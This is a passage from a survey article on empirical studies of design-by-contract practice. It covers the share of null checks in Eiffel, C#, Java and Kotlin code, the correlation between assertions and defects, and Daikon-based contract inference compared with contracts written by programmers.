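The precondition of `merge_right` shows how much the unit of counting matters. It has three clauses, normally on three lines, and one of them is a null check. Null checks are 33% of the clauses or lines. *Contracts in Practice* counts the preconditions that contain a null check, which gives 100% here.

The two C# projects that appear in both studies show the same effect. In the Labs Framework, 96% of preconditions contain a null check, but only 82% of precondition clauses are common-case, even though the common-case group includes more than null checks. For Quick Graph the figures are 94% and 81%.

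For Eiffel, Chalin counted lines. He found a test that a reference is not `Void` in 35% of all assertion lines:

| Type of assertion | Lines | Non-null tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | 138,960 | 63,003 | 45% |
| Postconditions | 111,420 | 22,187 | 20% |
| Class invariants | 19,794 | 9,672 | 49% |
| Inline checks | 8,563 | 2,811 | 33% |
| All, including conditions on loops | 280,187 | 97,682 | 35% |

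With his totals of 83,712 preconditions and 69,144 postconditions, these figures convert roughly into shares of whole contracts. At most 75% of preconditions contained one of the 63,003 tests, and the share was lower if some contained several. The same calculation gives a maximum of 32% for postconditions. It doesn't give a useful limit for invariants, because there were more tests than invariants. In the eight Eiffel projects of *Contracts in Practice*, the medians are 63% for preconditions and 33% for postconditions. The two Eiffel studies therefore agree quite well, although one reports 35% and the other an "overwhelming majority".

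The difference between Eiffel and C# is harder to attribute to the counting method. Schiller and colleagues compare Chalin's figure of 35% for null checks in Eiffel with their own mean of 66% in C#, and note that he counted lines. But Eiffel programmers normally put each clause on its own line, so counting clauses instead would probably not change the 35% much.

Another possible explanation is that C# programmers write a larger share of preconditions, which contain more null checks than postconditions do. This turns out to explain little. Suppose Chalin's code had contained 68% preconditions, 26% postconditions and 6% invariants, as in C#, with the same rate of null tests in each. The overall share would then have been:

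```
0.68 × 45% + 0.26 × 20% + 0.06 × 49% ≈ 39%
```

That narrows the 31-point gap by only four points, so most of the difference is probably real. The language may not be the cause, though, because the two samples also differ in age and in the software they contain.

### Conditions left as comments

Chalin found 13,756 lines of conditions written as comments, of which 9,752 (71%) were in postconditions. Comments made up 8.8% of postcondition lines and 1.1% of precondition lines. Chalin's text gives 3.5% for postconditions, but that figure is a share of all assertion lines.

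In his sample class from the Gobo libraries, for example, the routine `nxor` takes an array of truth values and returns true if exactly one of them is true. The precondition is a null check on the array. Three postcondition clauses cover arrays of no values, one value and two values. The general rule appears only in a comment, which includes the words "there exists one and only one". A faulty version that returned false for every array of three or more values would satisfy every clause that a machine can check.

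Whoever wrote this contract knew the complete condition but didn't write it in checkable form. Chalin suggests two reasons why programmers do this. A condition may be too complex for the notation, for example because it needs a quantifier, or it may take too long to evaluate while the program runs. Quick Graph's disabled invariants are a clear case of the second reason. The 8.8% doesn't measure how often programmers knew a stronger condition and wrote nothing.

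### Null checks, range checks and everything else

In the average C# project, presence checks are 74% of clauses and range checks are 7%, with 6% for lower and upper bounds and 1% for index bounds. The classifier can confuse these two types of range check on clauses like `idx >= 0`, but that doesn't affect the 7% total. Comparisons between expressions make up 5% of clauses, and indicators of an object's state another 5%, so each is nearly as common as range checks. People sometimes summarize these studies by saying that contracts are mostly null or range checks, which is literally true for C# but makes range checks sound more common than they are.

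The summary is untested for Eiffel. Neither Eiffel study counted range checks, and nobody has classified the 65% of assertion lines without a non-null test. Range checks alone would have to account for over 15% of assertion lines, about twice their share in C#, for null and range checks together to make up more than half. That is possible in libraries full of indexed data structures, but there is no evidence for it. The Java figures cover only null checks, quantifiers and `old`, so they don't show how common range checks are either.

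All of these figures also describe code written when programmers had to write most null checks themselves. As Chalin noted, the 2005 Eiffel standard made references non-null by default, and C# later added nullable reference types, so compilers can now do much of this checking. If all the plain null checks disappeared from the average C# project, about two-thirds of the remaining clauses would be application-specific, up from 22%. A new count could therefore find a much larger share of application-specific clauses even if programmers had written no more of them.

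## Assertions and argument checks in languages without contracts

Most programmers use languages that have no notation for contracts. In 2002 Karine Arnout and Bertrand Meyer asked whether code in these languages contains contracts anyway. They wrote, in a passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, that the contracts in Eiffel libraries might be only "a figment of the Eiffel programmer's obsession with this mechanism". The alternative was that other libraries might also contain contracts, in disguise, which they named the Closet Contract Conjecture.

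In Java, the bank account's deposit routine could hide its precondition like this:

```
void deposit(int amount) {
    if (amount < 0) throw new IllegalArgumentException();
    balance = balance + amount;
}
```

The exception serves the same purpose as `require amount >= 0`. Arnout and Meyer read a few classes of Microsoft's .NET library by hand, including its list, stack and queue, and found strong evidence that exceptions enforced contracts there. But these classes are weak evidence about ordinary code, because such checks are to be expected in data structures. A program cannot take an element off an empty stack, for example.

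### Five ways to write a contract in Java

Dietrich and colleagues searched for disguised contracts on a much larger scale. They took the 200 projects that other software on Maven Central, a public repository of Java libraries, depended on most, and kept the 176 with Java source code. They downloaded all 6,934 released versions and looked for 25 techniques in five categories. The categories were exceptions, as in the deposit example; calls to a library of ready-made checks; Java's `assert` statement; annotations, which are labels that programmers attach to a method, argument or field for a tool to read; and a naming convention from a tool called jContractor, which no project in the sample used.

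The table counts the checks in the latest version of each project. Methods that do nothing except throw an "unsupported operation" exception have their own row.

| Form | Example | Checks | Projects using it in any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception behind a condition | `if (amount < 0) throw ...` | 15,720 | 155 |
| Unsupported operation | `throw new UnsupportedOperationException()` | 3,084 | 122 |
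| Library call | `checkArgument(amount >= 0)` | 3,446 | 25 at most |
| Assertion | `assert amount >= 0` | 3,284 | 52 |
| Annotation | `deposit(@Min(0) int amount)` | 931 | 7 at most |

A method that always throws has the precondition `false`. This is the strongest precondition possible, because no caller can satisfy it.

To find the checks, the researchers' software parsed each source file and looked for `if` statements that throw one of a short list of exceptions, such as those for an illegal argument or an index out of bounds. It recognized library calls and annotations by the packages they come from. It ignored private methods because outside code cannot call them. A check with several clauses counts once. For example, a statistics library in the paper uses a single `if` to reject a probability below 0 or above 1, which counts as one check.

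In its last version, the median project had about one check for every 43 methods (0.023 per method). In the Eiffel projects of *Contracts in Practice*, between 25% and 90% of public routines had a contract. So the hidden contracts exist, but on this evidence they are much rarer than contracts in code by people who chose a language with contracts. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that if the conjecture is true, the rest must be hidden where their software couldn't find them.

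The software certainly missed some checks. The networking library HttpClient seemed to drop from 298 checks to 26 as it grew, but its developers had moved the checks into their own helper class, `Args`, which the latest release calls in 584 places. The software recognized only well-known checking libraries, so it missed all of these calls. For exceptions, the researchers could calculate the most they might have missed. Across all versions, they found 841,815 places where code creates one of the exceptions on their list, and they had already counted 624,269 of these as contracts. Even if all the rest were contracts too, they would have found 74% of the total. They had no such limit for home-made helpers, but these would have to be extremely common to close the gap with Eiffel.

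The checks were also concentrated in a few projects. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every project has the same number of checks and 1 when a single project has them all, was 0.74. It was 0.83 for assertions, half of which were in two search projects, Lucene and Elasticsearch. Two-thirds of the calls to checking libraries were in Guava and four parts of Spring, whose developers wrote those libraries. Hardly any other projects in the sample had adopted them.

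### Preconditions, postconditions and the classification rule

Dietrich and colleagues classified 22,969 of the checks as preconditions, 112 as postconditions and 100 as class invariants, so preconditions make up 99% of the classified checks. They left the 3,284 assertions unclassified because Java programmers use `assert` for several purposes.

Most of that 99% comes from the classification rule. The software counted every exception and every library call as a precondition, wherever it stood in the method, so only annotations could be classified as anything else. If a programmer computed a result, found it negative and threw an exception just before returning, that counted as a precondition too. The researchers ignored position because real precondition checks can come late in a method. In one example from the data-processing system Hadoop, a constructor has to do some arithmetic on its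 arguments before it can check whether they are acceptable.

Of the 931 annotations, 719 (77%) were preconditions, 112 were postconditions and 100 were invariants. The share of preconditions is much closer to the 68% that Schiller and colleagues found in C#, but 859 of the annotations are in Guava, so it mostly reflects one library's practice. Preconditions would outnumber postconditions by almost seven to one even if every assertion were a postcondition, which is stronger evidence that preconditions are more common. That ratio still depends on the rule for exceptions, so the size of the imbalance is unreliable, though its direction is believable.

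Programmers may be putting postconditions in unit tests instead. Dietrich and colleagues point out that a unit test, which runs a method on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value, contains a postcondition for that one case. For example, a test might deposit 50 into an account holding 100 and check that the balance is 150, which verifies the exact balance but only for that deposit. A Java project with good tests and no postconditions may therefore contain a lot of information about correct results, but none that covers all inputs.

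### Changes that can break callers

A library that strengthens a precondition or weakens a postcondition can break programs that relied on the old contract. Dietrich and colleagues made 674,412 comparisons of the contracts on a method in successive versions. Nothing had changed in 97% of them. They found 2,777 strengthened preconditions and seven weakened postconditions, together 0.4% of the total.

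One of the seven was in the logging library SLF4J. Version 1.7.8 guaranteed that a method would never return null, and version 1.7.9 dropped the guarantee, although programmers expect such a small version change to be safe. A more drastic change was a strengthened precondition in Commons CLI, a library for reading command-line options. A public method that worked in version 1.0 only threw an exception in version 1.1, with a message that the method was not meant for callers to use.

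Many of the 2,777 cases are probably harmless. If a method always crashed when given null, adding a null check changes little besides the error message. The method already required a non-null argument, and the check only makes that precondition explicit.

The same two changes are unsafe when a subclass replaces a method of its parent. Code written for the parent has to work with the subclass too, a requirement known as Liskov's Substitution Principle, so the new method must not require more or guarantee less. Dietrich and colleagues examined 2,382 pairs of methods involving contracts, and in 1,242 (52%) the subclass had the stronger precondition. For example, the database library Hibernate has a general class for dialects of the query language SQL, with a method that accepts any offset. The subclass for the Ingres database throws an exception if the offset is negative, and the parent's documentation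 doesn't mention this. None of the pairs had a weaker postcondition in the subclass, which is unsurprising because so few methods had postconditions.

These counts include some false positives. ASM, a library for processing compiled Java code, has classes for checking that code is well formed, which throw an exception when a check fails. The software counted these exceptions as preconditions, but they report the result of the check that the caller requested.

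### Contracts in Android apps

Ferreira and colleagues extended the same software to Android apps, adding support for Kotlin, a newer language that Google prefers for Android. Their sample was 2,390 open-source apps from F-Droid, an alternative app store, of which 1,767 were in Java and 623 in Kotlin. They kept the five categories but searched for 248 constructs, including 136 annotations, many of them specific to Android, and this greatly changed the results.

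| Checks in latest versions | Java | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 115,861 (86%) | 17,490 (79%) |
| Exceptions | 15,195 (11%) | 2,187 (10%) |
| Assertions | 2,217 (2%) | 2,370 (11%) |
| Library calls | 1,125 (1%) | 9 (under 0.1%) |

Annotations had made up 3.5% of the checks in the Maven projects. Most annotations in the apps come from AndroidX, a set of Android support libraries that the earlier study did not cover. Kotlin's higher share of assertions is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers counted the standard functions `require` and `check` as assertions, although they throw the same exceptions as a hand-written argument check.

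Most apps specify few contracts. The paper's abstract states that most specify none, but the paper reports at least one annotation in 1,774 of the 2,390 apps (74%). Among apps with more than one version, the median app had seven checks and 334 methods in its latest version. A minority of apps account for the large totals, and some of them share code. Two versions of the Telegram messaging app, for example, appear in the sample as separate projects, with 5,552 and 5,549 annotations.

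In Java, the most common annotation is `@NonNull` from AndroidX, with 45,399 of the 85,627 preconditions (53%) and 12,943 of the 30,224 postconditions (43%). `@Nullable` is second, with 18,236 preconditions (21%) and 6,945 postconditions (23%). Ferreira and colleagues report that at least 81% of Java preconditions are related to null checking, but they include `@Nullable`. On an argument, `@Nullable` means that null is allowed, which is useful documentation, but as a precondition it is always true. Among the ten most common kinds of precondition, those that forbid null still make up 59% of all Java preconditions, and some of the ordinary exceptions must be null checks as well. Presence checks are therefore a majority here too, though a smaller one than the reported 81%.

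Unsafe changes (strengthened preconditions and weakened postconditions) made up 2,515 of 33,880 comparisons, or 7.4%, against 0.4% in the Maven projects. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Ferreira and colleagues compared an app's first version with its last, so a single comparison could cover years of changes. Unsafe changes probably also do less harm in apps, since most of the code that calls an app's methods is in the same app, and its developers can correct the methods and their callers together.

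The researchers also surveyed 16 programmers about contracts. All but one used them, usually to improve quality and catch bugs, and three complained about having to update contracts when the code changes. Fourteen rated tools that detect contract violations as very important, and 11 said the same of tools that suggest contracts. The sample came partly from the researchers' contacts and students, and nine of the 16 had never developed for Android. Because nearly all of them used contracts, the sample can't represent developers whose apps typically contain seven checks.

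### Null checks after the type system takes them over

In Kotlin, a variable of type `String` cannot hold null. To allow null, a programmer has to write `String?`, and the compiler then rejects code that uses the value without first making sure it isn't null. For a `String` parameter, the type takes the place of a contract requiring a non-null argument, and the compiler enforces this requirement before the program runs.

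As a result, Kotlin programmers rarely write null checks by hand. Ferreira and colleagues found that these checks made up about 3% of Kotlin preconditions, 7% of postconditions and under 1% of class invariants. The language's default matters a great deal. In Python, type annotations are optional, and a study of 9,655 projects by Di Grazia and Pradel, which Ferreira and colleagues summarize, found them in less than 10% of the places where they could appear.

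The Kotlin apps, the best available test, give little sign that programmers freed from null checks write richer conditions instead, as Schiller and colleagues hoped they would. The most common precondition in these apps is `@StringRes`, which says that an integer must be the identifier of text stored with the app. Similar annotations cover identifiers of images, colours and other resources. Together with an annotation for integers that encode a colour, these make up 2,770 of the 5,810 Kotlin preconditions, or 48%. Like a null check, each distinguishes one kind of value from another, and a more detailed type system could check that too.

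Kotlin programmers did not write more checks of other kinds either. With the obvious null checks removed, the Java apps had 15,286 exceptions, assertions and library calls for 1.99 million non-private methods and constructors, or about 7.7 per thousand. The Kotlin apps had 4,566 for 0.61 million, or about 7.5 per thousand. The comparison is rough, because different people wrote the Java and Kotlin apps, and some of the remaining Java exceptions test for null. But if writing null checks had kept Java programmers from writing better contracts, the Kotlin rate should be higher.

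The paper's inference that Kotlin developers tend to favour postconditions is almost certainly wrong, because the researchers' software counted any listed annotation on a method as a postcondition. By that count, postconditions are the most common type of contract in Kotlin, at 39%, ahead of invariants at 32% and preconditions at 30%, whereas in Java 65% are preconditions. The annotation most often counted as a postcondition, with 2,289 of the 7,632 cases, is `@SuppressLint`, which tells a code-checking tool to ignore a warning. Next is `@VisibleForTesting`, with 1,663, which explains why a method is not private. Several others state which thread may call the method, which is, if anything, a precondition. Of the ten annotations most often counted as postconditions, which cover 91% of the total, only `@ColorInt` describes the value that a method returns, and it appears 244 times.

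Kotlin has a notation for one kind of postcondition. A programmer can declare that if a function returns normally, its argument was not null, and the compiler will rely on this in the code after the call. The feature is still experimental and appeared only once, in one app.

### What inline assertions check

C and C++ programmers have long used assertions, usually through a macro that stops the program when a condition is false. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, examined the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub in 2014 and found that programmers had added at least ten assertions to each of 69 projects. The same researchers' corrected data, in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, show assertions in 7.6% of the functions in those 69 projects, with 9.8% in C++ and 5.9% in C.

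Java programmers use assertions less. In *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, Kochhar and Lo (2017) studied 185 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, again leaving out those with fewer than ten assertions, and found assertions in 1.5% of about two million methods. One likely reason is that Java ignores assertions unless somebody switches them on when starting the program. Oracle therefore tells programmers not to use them to check the arguments of public methods, because those checks should always run.

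Two small samples show what the assertions test. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 commits (sets of saved changes) from Linux and the database MySQL that fixed bugs and added assertions. In 48 of them they could connect an assertion to the fix, and they sorted these by purpose, allowing more than one label:

| Purpose | MySQL | Linux | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the system | 11 | 12 | 23 |
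| Comparison with null or zero | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Locks and other concurrency | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Bounds and ranges | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Condition that should be impossible | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Memory and pointers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Assertion planned for later | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Comparisons with null or zero make up 28% of the labels, close to the 33% of Eiffel inline checks that Chalin found test for `Void`. Checks on the system's state are more common than comparisons with null or zero. In one MySQL fix, the code restarts a transaction and then asserts that the restart returned the success code.

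Kochhar and Lo sorted 575 Java methods that contained an assertion and had also changed in a bug fix. Eight kinds of condition emerged. A large number checked for null, and others checked that:

- a process was in the right state
- a queue or other resource had been initialized
- a file or directory existed
- the current thread held a lock
- a value lay above a minimum or below a maximum
- two arrays had the same length, or an index was valid
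- the program had not reached a branch that should be unreachable

They did not report how many assertions were of each kind. Both samples come only from code involved in bug fixes, where programmers may have been more alert than usual to what could go wrong.

Inline assertions seem more varied than the contracts in C# or the annotations in Android apps, because an assertion can also refer to local variables and internal flags that a caller never sees. Like ordinary contracts, these assertions state something the code needs in order to continue. Neither list has a category for checking that a function has computed the right answer. For instance, the assertion about equal array lengths comes from a method in the machine-learning library Mahout that merges two arrays. It would pass even if the merge were wrong, as long as the inputs matched in size.

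### Assertions and the number of defects

If simple assertions prevented many bugs, their simplicity would matter less. Three studies are often cited as evidence that they do.

The earliest study is *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* by Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006). It examined two commercial Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically, and compared each file's assertion density with its fault density. Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* says that bug tracker records made it fairly easy to link each fault to a source file, and describes the result as a "definite negative correlation". Casalnuovo and colleagues call the correlation small. Both can be right, since a weak correlation may still be statistically clear.

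Casalnuovo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 69 projects, function by function. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug" or "fix" in commit descriptions. Since most functions had no recorded fixes, they used a two-stage model. One stage estimated the odds that a function had any bug fixes, and the other estimated the number of fixes among functions with at least one fix and one assertion. Both stages accounted for how many lines programmers added to the function and how many developers worked on it. They originally found that functions with more assertions had slightly fewer bug fixes.

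That result reversed when the researchers wrote a better tool for matching changes to functions and improved their list of bug-fix words. Functions with more assertions then had slightly more bug fixes. The original method relied on a heading that the version-control system Git prints above each change. Git takes this heading from the nearest earlier line that looks like the start of a function, so the method attributed a newly added function to the one above it and sometimes used a label inside a function as the function's name.

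Kochhar and Lo's replication in Java reported a favourable link, as the original study did. The table converts the coefficients of all three models into the change associated with each additional assertion.

| Analysis | Functions or methods | Odds of any bug fix | Number of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, original | 909,421 | −8% | −1% |
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, corrected | 1,689,229 | +3% | +5% |
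| Kochhar and Lo | 1,903,098 | −3% | −1% |

In the kind of model Kochhar and Lo used, their 3% for adding the first assertion is a reduction in the odds that a method has any bug fix, although they describe it as a reduction in the number of bugs. They also took method names from the Git log with the command that had caused an error in Casalnuovo and colleagues' study, so their result may contain the same error and can't count as independent confirmation.

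With millions of functions, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. In the corrected data, the number of assertions accounts for about 0.015% of the variation in whether a function had a bug fix, and the number of developers accounts for 10%. The only larger figure for assertions is 2.25% of the variation in the number of fixes, among functions with few developers, and there functions with more assertions tended to have more fixes. Casalnuovo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that assertions generally affect defects. Hall, Shippey and colleagues also set out to test the original claim in *Assert use and defectiveness in industrial code*, and found no evidence for it, according to Ferreira and colleagues. However, that study examined the test classes of two Java telecom systems, and an assertion in a test serves a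 different purpose from one in the program itself.

Even a strong correlation would not show that assertions prevent bugs. Functions with assertions differ from other functions in many ways, and the models allow for only two of them, lines and developers. For example, Casalnuovo and colleagues found in both versions of their data that the people who add assertions to a function tend to have made more of the commits to it than their colleagues. If people who know a function well make fewer mistakes in it, that function could have more assertions and fewer bugs without the assertions doing anything. (Part of this pattern is automatic, because someone who commits to a function ten times has ten chances to add an assertion.)

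Other mechanisms push the correlation the opposite way. Programmers often add an assertion while fixing a bug, as in the 48 commits from Linux and MySQL, so the bug leads to the assertion. The models compare totals over a function's whole history, so they don't show which came first. An assertion can also expose a bug that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and fixing that bug adds a defect to the function's record. Assertions should reduce the number of bugs programmers make and increase the number they find, but a count of bug fixes combines the two effects.

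Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides where the assertions and faults go. In one experiment that Casalnuovo and colleagues describe, Shrestha and Rutherford planted faults in a small set of Java classes. Java's built-in runtime checks caught 11% of the faults, and JML contracts caught more than half of the rest. This is good evidence that contracts detect faults, at least planted ones in carefully specified classes. It is harder to test whether contracts lead programmers to write better code. Müller and colleagues gave graduate students programming tasks with and without assertions. Assertions seemed to reduce the effort of extending existing code but increase the effort of writing new code. The programs written with assertions were also slightly more reliable, but there were too few students to be confident of any of these results.

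## What programmers could have written, and why they did not

To estimate which contracts programmers left out, researchers have recorded programs as they ran, used a tool to propose conditions that held on every run, and compared those conditions with the programmers' own contracts. The tool is usually Daikon, which Michael Ernst and his colleagues built.

### How Daikon infers a contract

Daikon works entirely from recorded values. The documentation of its Eiffel version, *CITADEL*, describes four steps:

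1. An "instrumenter" changes the program so that it saves the values of its variables to a file at certain points, such as the start and end of each routine.
2. The developer runs the changed program on a set of tests.
3. Daikon takes a list of templates, such as "x is not null" or "x = y + z", and fills them in with the program's variables. It then discards every condition that any of the recorded values contradict.
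4. Another tool turns the remaining conditions into contracts and can insert them in the source code.

Suppose the tests call the bank account's `deposit` routine three times:

| Balance before | Amount | Balance after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 150 | 20 | 170 |
| 170 | 30 | 200 |

The first call fits `amount = 50` and `balance = 3 * amount`, but the second contradicts both, so Daikon drops them. The condition `balance = old balance + amount` holds for all three calls and is the postcondition a careful programmer would write. But `amount >= 20` and `balance > old balance` also hold for all three, and both are wrong because the routine accepts a deposit of 0. In practice, three calls would be too few, since Daikon uses statistical rules to decide whether it has seen enough data to report a condition. Even so, a condition can pass those rules and still be true only of the test inputs.

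Better tests would get rid of those two conditions, but they wouldn't help if the routine had a bug. If the code wrongly deducted 1 from every deposit, every run would fit `balance = old balance + amount - 1`, and Daikon would propose that as the contract. The corrected code would then violate it. As Staats, Hong and colleagues point out in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), no tool can perfectly extract what a program should do from what it does.

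Inferred contracts are therefore best suited to regression testing, where a developer takes conditions from a working version and checks that they still hold in the next one. With new code, someone has to decide which conditions are intended.

### Twenty-five Eiffel classes

*Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* (Meyer, 2009) explains that before CITADEL, researchers had applied Daikon only to languages without contracts, such as Java. Eiffel programmers had already written contracts, so the inferred contracts could be compared with theirs. *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) made this comparison for 25 classes, some from widely used libraries and some written by students.

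Daikon produced more than 19,500 clauses for these classes. For every 100 clauses that programmers wrote, it produced roughly 750, of which about 250 were incorrect or irrelevant. The other 500 included about 60 of the programmers' 100 clauses and about 440 relevant clauses that the programmers had not written. These numbers are rough because they combine several averages.

A clause can be true and relevant but add nothing because other clauses already imply it, so the 440 new clauses don't mean that the programmers' contracts were only a fifth as strong as they could have been. The new clauses may also be mostly simple. Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) complain in *Inferring Better Contracts* that inference tools tend to produce simple assertions, the same ones that programmers find easy to write. The 40 missing clauses show a limitation of Daikon, which can only find conditions that fit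 its templates, while a programmer can write any condition the language allows.

The useless third may be due more to CITADEL than to inference in general. Schiller and colleagues blame most of the uninteresting clauses on CITADEL, which did not tell Daikon which variables it made sense to compare. Without that information, Daikon might report the true but useless fact that the month is always less than the year. Staats and colleagues cite a lower error rate from the same Eiffel study, in which an average of 10% of the clauses inferred with large test suites were incorrect, with a range of 0% to 60%.

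Schiller and colleagues also object that library classes and student assignments probably have more documentation than typical code. If so, programmers may leave out even more in ordinary code than the Eiffel results suggest.

Wei and colleagues later built a tool that starts from the programmer's simple contracts and infers more sophisticated ones, including implications and "for all" conditions. On a production library of lists, arrays, stacks, queues and hash tables, it inferred 75% of the complete contracts without human help. So a program could infer most of the strong conditions missing from those classes using only the code, its simple contracts and some test runs. The inferred contracts still described what the code did, so somebody would have to confirm that this was what the library's designers wanted.

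### What the four C# projects left out

Schiller and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Labs Framework, Mishra Reader, Sando and Quick Graph, the four C# projects they had examined closely. They wrote a tool called Celeriac, which records the values in a running C# program, and used it on one component of each project. For Mishra Reader they used the application normally, and for Sando they ran its integration tests. They sorted Daikon's output into the same types as the developers' contracts.

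The table shows the share of clauses that were application-specific, meaning they depended on what the particular program does. The last column comes from the paper's counts.

| Project | Written by developers | Inferred, all clauses | Inferred, without frame conditions | Inferred, without frame conditions or constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs Framework | 21% | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Mishra Reader | 18% | 27% | 45% | 28% |
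| Sando | 8% | 42% | 57% | 47% |
| Quick Graph | 24% | 20% | 37% | 24% |

Frame conditions, which state that a method leaves a variable unchanged, make up 27% to 46% of the inferred clauses in each project, because most methods leave most variables alone. Developers almost never write them. When frame conditions are excluded, application-specific clauses make up a larger share of the inferred contracts than of the written ones in all four projects, and the researchers conclude that developers miss many chances to write such clauses.

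However, many of those clauses state only that a variable has a constant value, which the researchers attribute to the limited tests. For example, they ran Mishra Reader with a single username and password, so these never changed in the data Daikon analyzed. If all of these clauses are also excluded, which is probably slightly too strict, the gap almost disappears for the Labs Framework and Quick Graph, but it remains for Mishra Reader and is very large for Sando.

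Percentages also don't show how many conditions the developers left out. The Sando component that builds the search index has 34 classes, and its developers had written 17 contracts for it. Daikon proposed 161 state updates, which compare a value before and after a call, such as a count that never goes down. It also proposed 629 clauses about indicators of an object's state and 502 implications. Some of these describe the states an object goes through. For example, an indexer is either usable or disposed of, and once it is unusable, a certain field is null. A programmer would learn something about how the class works from reading these clauses, but rarely from reading a null check.

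Daikon also inferred more postconditions than preconditions in every project, even when frame conditions are left out, whereas C# developers mostly write more preconditions. There were evidently plenty of true statements to make about results. But Daikon has more values to compare at the end of a method, where the old values, new values and returned value are all available, so its output doesn't show how many postconditions would have been worth writing.

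Inference did better than the developers only in some cases. In Quick Graph, many of the application-specific contracts Daikon inferred were less expressive than the developer's own, partly because Daikon can't build a condition that passes arguments to a helper method. Its contracts for all four projects also lack most kinds of implication, because it found implications only for methods that return true or false.

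### Two developers choose from a list

A developer might leave out a condition because it never occurred to them, because writing it was too much trouble, or because they didn't want it. To investigate, Schiller and colleagues gave one developer from Mishra Reader and one from Sando a tool that listed the inferred contracts for their own component. The developers could insert each contract with a single click, as code or as documentation, or reject it as false or as an implementation detail. Each used the tool for about an hour and then gave an interview.

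| | Mishra Reader | Sando |
|---|---|---|
| Size of component | 80 classes, 300 methods | 34 classes, 182 methods |
| Contracts before the session | 11 | 17 |
| Suggestions inserted | 13 | 35 |
| Null checks among them | 11 | 25 |
| Suggestions rejected as false | 28 | 0 |

The Mishra Reader developer's other two choices were that a result is not negative and that a method sets a flag to show that data has loaded. Besides the null checks, the Sando developer inserted three checks for blank strings, two for empty collections, two for indicators of an object's state, one that a result is a valid number and one that a line number is not negative. The last of his 35, a precondition that a string always had one particular value, was wrong because this was true only in the tests.

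Presence checks therefore made up about 85% of each developer's choices. They were also common among the clauses Daikon inferred, at about 72% for Mishra Reader and 61% for Sando. These two percentages leave out frame conditions, constants and implications, and a quirk in Daikon kept the tool from showing most of the implications. The Mishra Reader developer made only 13 choices, so the preference for presence checks could easily be chance. The Sando developer's preference seems less likely to be chance, although neither developer could have read thousands of suggestions in an hour.

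Both developers used the new contracts in the same places and for the same purposes as before. The Mishra Reader developer kept to public methods. The Sando developer, who had never used class invariants, added one during the session but later removed it. For preconditions he asked himself how other people could "mess up" when calling the method, and for postconditions how his code, or a future version of it, could "blow up". Those questions lead naturally to checks for missing data, because missing data makes programs crash, but not to a condition like `balance = old balance + amount`, since a wrong balance may not crash anything.

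Ten of the 28 rejected suggestions concerned the exact type of a value, a category that the researchers had left out of their counts. Of the remaining suggestions, the developer called 18 false and accepted 13. The counts of what developers "could have written", which the previous section used in its comparison, include clauses like these 18, so they must be too high, at least for Mishra Reader.

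### How well people judge inferred conditions

The Mishra Reader developer relied on intuition and his knowledge of the project to decide which suggestions were true. Staats and colleagues tested how well people make such judgements when they don't know the code. They recruited 30 students in South Korea, 11 graduate and 19 undergraduate, and gave each one of three small Java classes, which implemented a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function. Each student first wrote five conditions of their own to become familiar with the class, then marked between 84 and 127 conditions from Daikon as correct or incorrect.

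Daikon had inferred the conditions from only 1,000 random test inputs, so many of the conditions were incorrect. To identify these, the researchers ran 100,000 more random inputs, tested each class for another 24 hours, and examined by hand every condition that no test had contradicted. They told the students to assume that the code was right, so the students only had to decide whether each condition matched the code. The table shows the average share of conditions that each group misjudged, excluding any that students did not answer.

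| Class | Students | Correct conditions misjudged | Incorrect conditions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Graduate | 9% | 45% |
| Stack | Undergraduate | 26% | 59% |
| Matrix | Graduate | 24% | 26% |
| Matrix | Undergraduate | 31% | 40% |
| Polynomial | Graduate | 29% | 54% |
| Polynomial | Undergraduate | 32% | 45% |

In two of the six groups, the students accepted more than half of the incorrect conditions, which is worse than random guessing on those conditions. For the polynomial class, 70 of the 84 conditions were correct and 14 were incorrect. An undergraduate with the average error rates for that class would keep 48 of the correct conditions and 6 of the incorrect ones. The review would reduce the share of incorrect conditions from 17% to 12%, but it would also discard 22 correct ones.

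The researchers expected students to accept some incorrect conditions, because rejecting one requires thinking of a case that breaks it. They were surprised at how many correct conditions the students rejected. They examined the complexity of the program, the students' grades and experience, and the form of the conditions, but nothing they measured explained much of the difference.

The students may have had an unfairly hard task. The researchers had removed all the preconditions, partly because several were clearly false and had confused people in a trial run. Schiller and colleagues object that a postcondition is hard to judge without knowing which inputs the method may receive. In the `deposit` example, `balance >= old balance` is true only if amounts can't be negative. Each group also had only three to seven students.

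An earlier experiment by Nimmer and Ernst, which Staats and colleagues describe, gave a more encouraging result. Its 33 participants, mostly graduate students, used Daikon's output with a static checker, ESC/Java, and usually found it easy to remove incorrect conditions. The checker identified the conditions it couldn't prove, so participants didn't have to find every counterexample themselves. People seem to need this kind of help to review suggested contracts reliably, even when the code is short and they can assume it is correct.

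### Effort, and what it earns

Schiller and colleagues give three main reasons why programmers write simple contracts: the effort of writing them, the limitations of the tools, and lack of training. They argue that one more contract brings little expected benefit, particularly to a developer who checks contracts only at run time.

The team behind Spec#, an extended version of C# that preceded Code Contracts, came to a similar view from experience. Spec# had a static verifier to prove the contracts programmers wrote. *Specification and Verification*, by Barnett, Fähndrich and colleagues, looks back on six years of the project. The team expected programmers to take a long time to write specifications good enough for effective verification, so they also made Spec# check contracts at run time, which gave even a partial specification some immediate value. The published version of the paper lists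 as a key insight that programmers would state more about their code if they got some benefit from doing so.

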